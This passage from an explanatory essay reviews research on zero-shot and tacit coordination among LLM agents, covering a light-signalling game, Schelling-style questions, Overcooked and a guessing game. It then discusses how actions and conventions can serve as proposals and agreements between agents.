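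The programs in Chirra and colleagues' tests scored up to 21.9 when paired with copies of themselves, under a stricter rule that gave a team zero if it lost all its lives. But a model that can test a strategy for two hours has an easier task than one that must interpret each hint as it arrives, so the two sets of scores don't show how much models have improved at interpreting a partner's hints.

### A light with no agreed meaning

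*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem to one choice in a two-player game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall. She can switch a light on or off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. The team gains 10 points if Bob names the animal correctly, loses 10 if he is wrong, and gains half a point if he declines to guess. "On means cat" and "on means dog" would work equally well, but the players can't agree on one beforehand.

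If Bob acts on the light and reads it as Alice intended with probability *p*, signalling earns an average of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10, points. Removing the wall earns a certain 5 points, so Alice should use the light only if *p* is above 0.75. If there is no reason to expect one convention over the other, *p* is 0.5 and signalling earns an average of 0 points.

Many models used it anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on for a cat because that was "usually" what it meant, and GPT-5.2 guessed "dog" because that was the "natural convention". Some models switched the light on whichever animal they saw, so it carried no information. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of trials, but in only about 5% when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. It apparently expected the copy to share its convention, although it didn't follow one consistently.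 Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, almost always removed the wall. Newer models weren't reliably better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues then instructed all the agents to avoid any convention that they could swap for an equivalent one. The agents consistently removed the wall and collected their 5 points. But the same instruction made them too cautious in games where they had time to develop a convention by playing.

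### Converging without messages

Agents can sometimes match each other's choices without seeing them. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The aim was to pick the same answer as an unseen partner, which people do by choosing something that stands out. When the instructions asked them to coordinate, the main group of open models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. More reasoning didn't help, and models sometimes gave elaborate arguments for picking whatever came first in a shuffled list. When asked for the answer most culturally relevant to people, the models did as well as people or better.

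Each of those choices stood alone, so nobody could learn from a mismatch. The cooking game Overcooked V2 includes two layouts where partners have to settle on a convention as they play. When programs that Fable wrote in separate runs were paired on these layouts, they averaged 172 and 218 points, nearly as many as when each was paired with a copy of itself. The best of four earlier training methods scored 6 and 23. Chirra and colleagues read the programs and found that they signalled which convention they would follow, detected when a partner departed from it, and changed their behaviour to establish another. This is close to proposing and counter-proposing through actions. Shared knowledge from the models' training may have helped, but GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the game's six layouts, and its programs still beat the earlier methods on all of them.

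In a group guessing game that Ramesh and colleagues used, ten agents each submit a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target within 50 rounds. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many others are playing, so if they all make a large correction at once, the total overshoots. Teams using a small Qwen3 model won 61.0% and 60.5% of the time in two series of 200 games. After the researchers trained the model on rated Hanabi moves, teams using it won 73.0% and 71.5%.

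### Proposing, accepting and rejecting by action

If Kim carries her lamp to the study while Bill watches, she may be proposing to put it there. Bill can accept by fetching a table for it or bringing a matching lamp. When one agent copies another's new way of doing something where the other can see it, Omicini and colleagues interpret the imitation as accepting the practice. But Bill might have fetched the table anyway, just as one of Hume's rowers might be rowing only to get himself across. Actions are better evidence that an agent has kept a commitment than that it has made one. An agent that does what it promised in full view of its partner doesn't also have to report it.

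An action is a poor way to propose what somebody else should do. A sergeant's footprints direct his soldiers only because he told them to follow his tracks. Kim also can't show, just by carrying her lamp into the study, that she is doing so on condition that Bill brings the chairs, or why she prefers her lamp to his.

Rejection is harder still, because it may come after the other agent has already done the work. Suppose carrying the lamp in uses 3 points, carrying it out again uses another 3, and Bill objects to one proposal in five. If Kim acts first, she wastes 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points on average. If a proposal and a reply use 1 point each, asking first uses 2, so she should carry the lamp in without asking. But if she has to cut a rug worth 40 points to fit the room, and it would be worthless if Bill objected, acting first wastes 0.2 × 40 = 8 points on average, so she should ask first.

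Once Kim has placed her lamp, Bill may also leave it there without preferring it. Suppose his own lamp would have been worth 2 points more to the team. He would have said so if Kim had asked first, but swapping the lamps now would take more effort than the 2 points are worth. So he leaves hers in place, and Kim can't distinguish this from approval. She may then choose the rest of the furniture to suit a preference he doesn't have.

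She can reduce both problems by making the first step small and easy to reverse. If she lifts the lamp and pauses, Bill has time to shake his head or stand in the doorway. This works only if he is watching and understands why she has stopped.

### When a convention replaces an agreement

Partners who often act together may not need a new proposal each time. Andrighetto, Tummolini and colleagues argue in *A convention or (tacit) agreement betwixt us* that a settled convention creates tacit agreements. They use David Lewis's definition, under which a regular practice is a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and therefore has good reason to follow it too. Everyone must also want the others to follow it, another practice must have been possible, and all of this must be common knowledge. For example, drivers keep to the right because they expect strangers to do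 the same. Similarly, if Kim and Bill have always let whoever carries the first piece into a room furnish it, then once Kim carries a lamp into the study, they have tacitly agreed that she will furnish it.

An agent that merely observes another's action has grounds to predict what the other will do, but not to complain if the prediction turns out wrong. In one of Andrighetto and colleagues' examples, Alice needs a car tomorrow. She overhears Bob accepting a lift and concludes that his will be free, so she makes no other arrangements. Her conclusion alone gives him no duty to her. If he confirms it, even with a nod, he must warn her if his plans change or, if it is too late for that, leave her the car or make up for her loss. Andrighetto and colleagues think a convention can supply this confirmation without a nod or a message, provided that silence counts as confirming what others expect and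 that the agents aren't hostile to each other.

A convention resolves much of the difficulty with late rejections. Bill knows what Kim will mean by lifting something before she does it, so he can object to the practice in advance instead of undoing her work. But a convention covers only situations that recur, and Kim can't learn from it that Bill has a better lamp this time. If she needs to know that before she commits herself, she still has to ask or he has to tell her.
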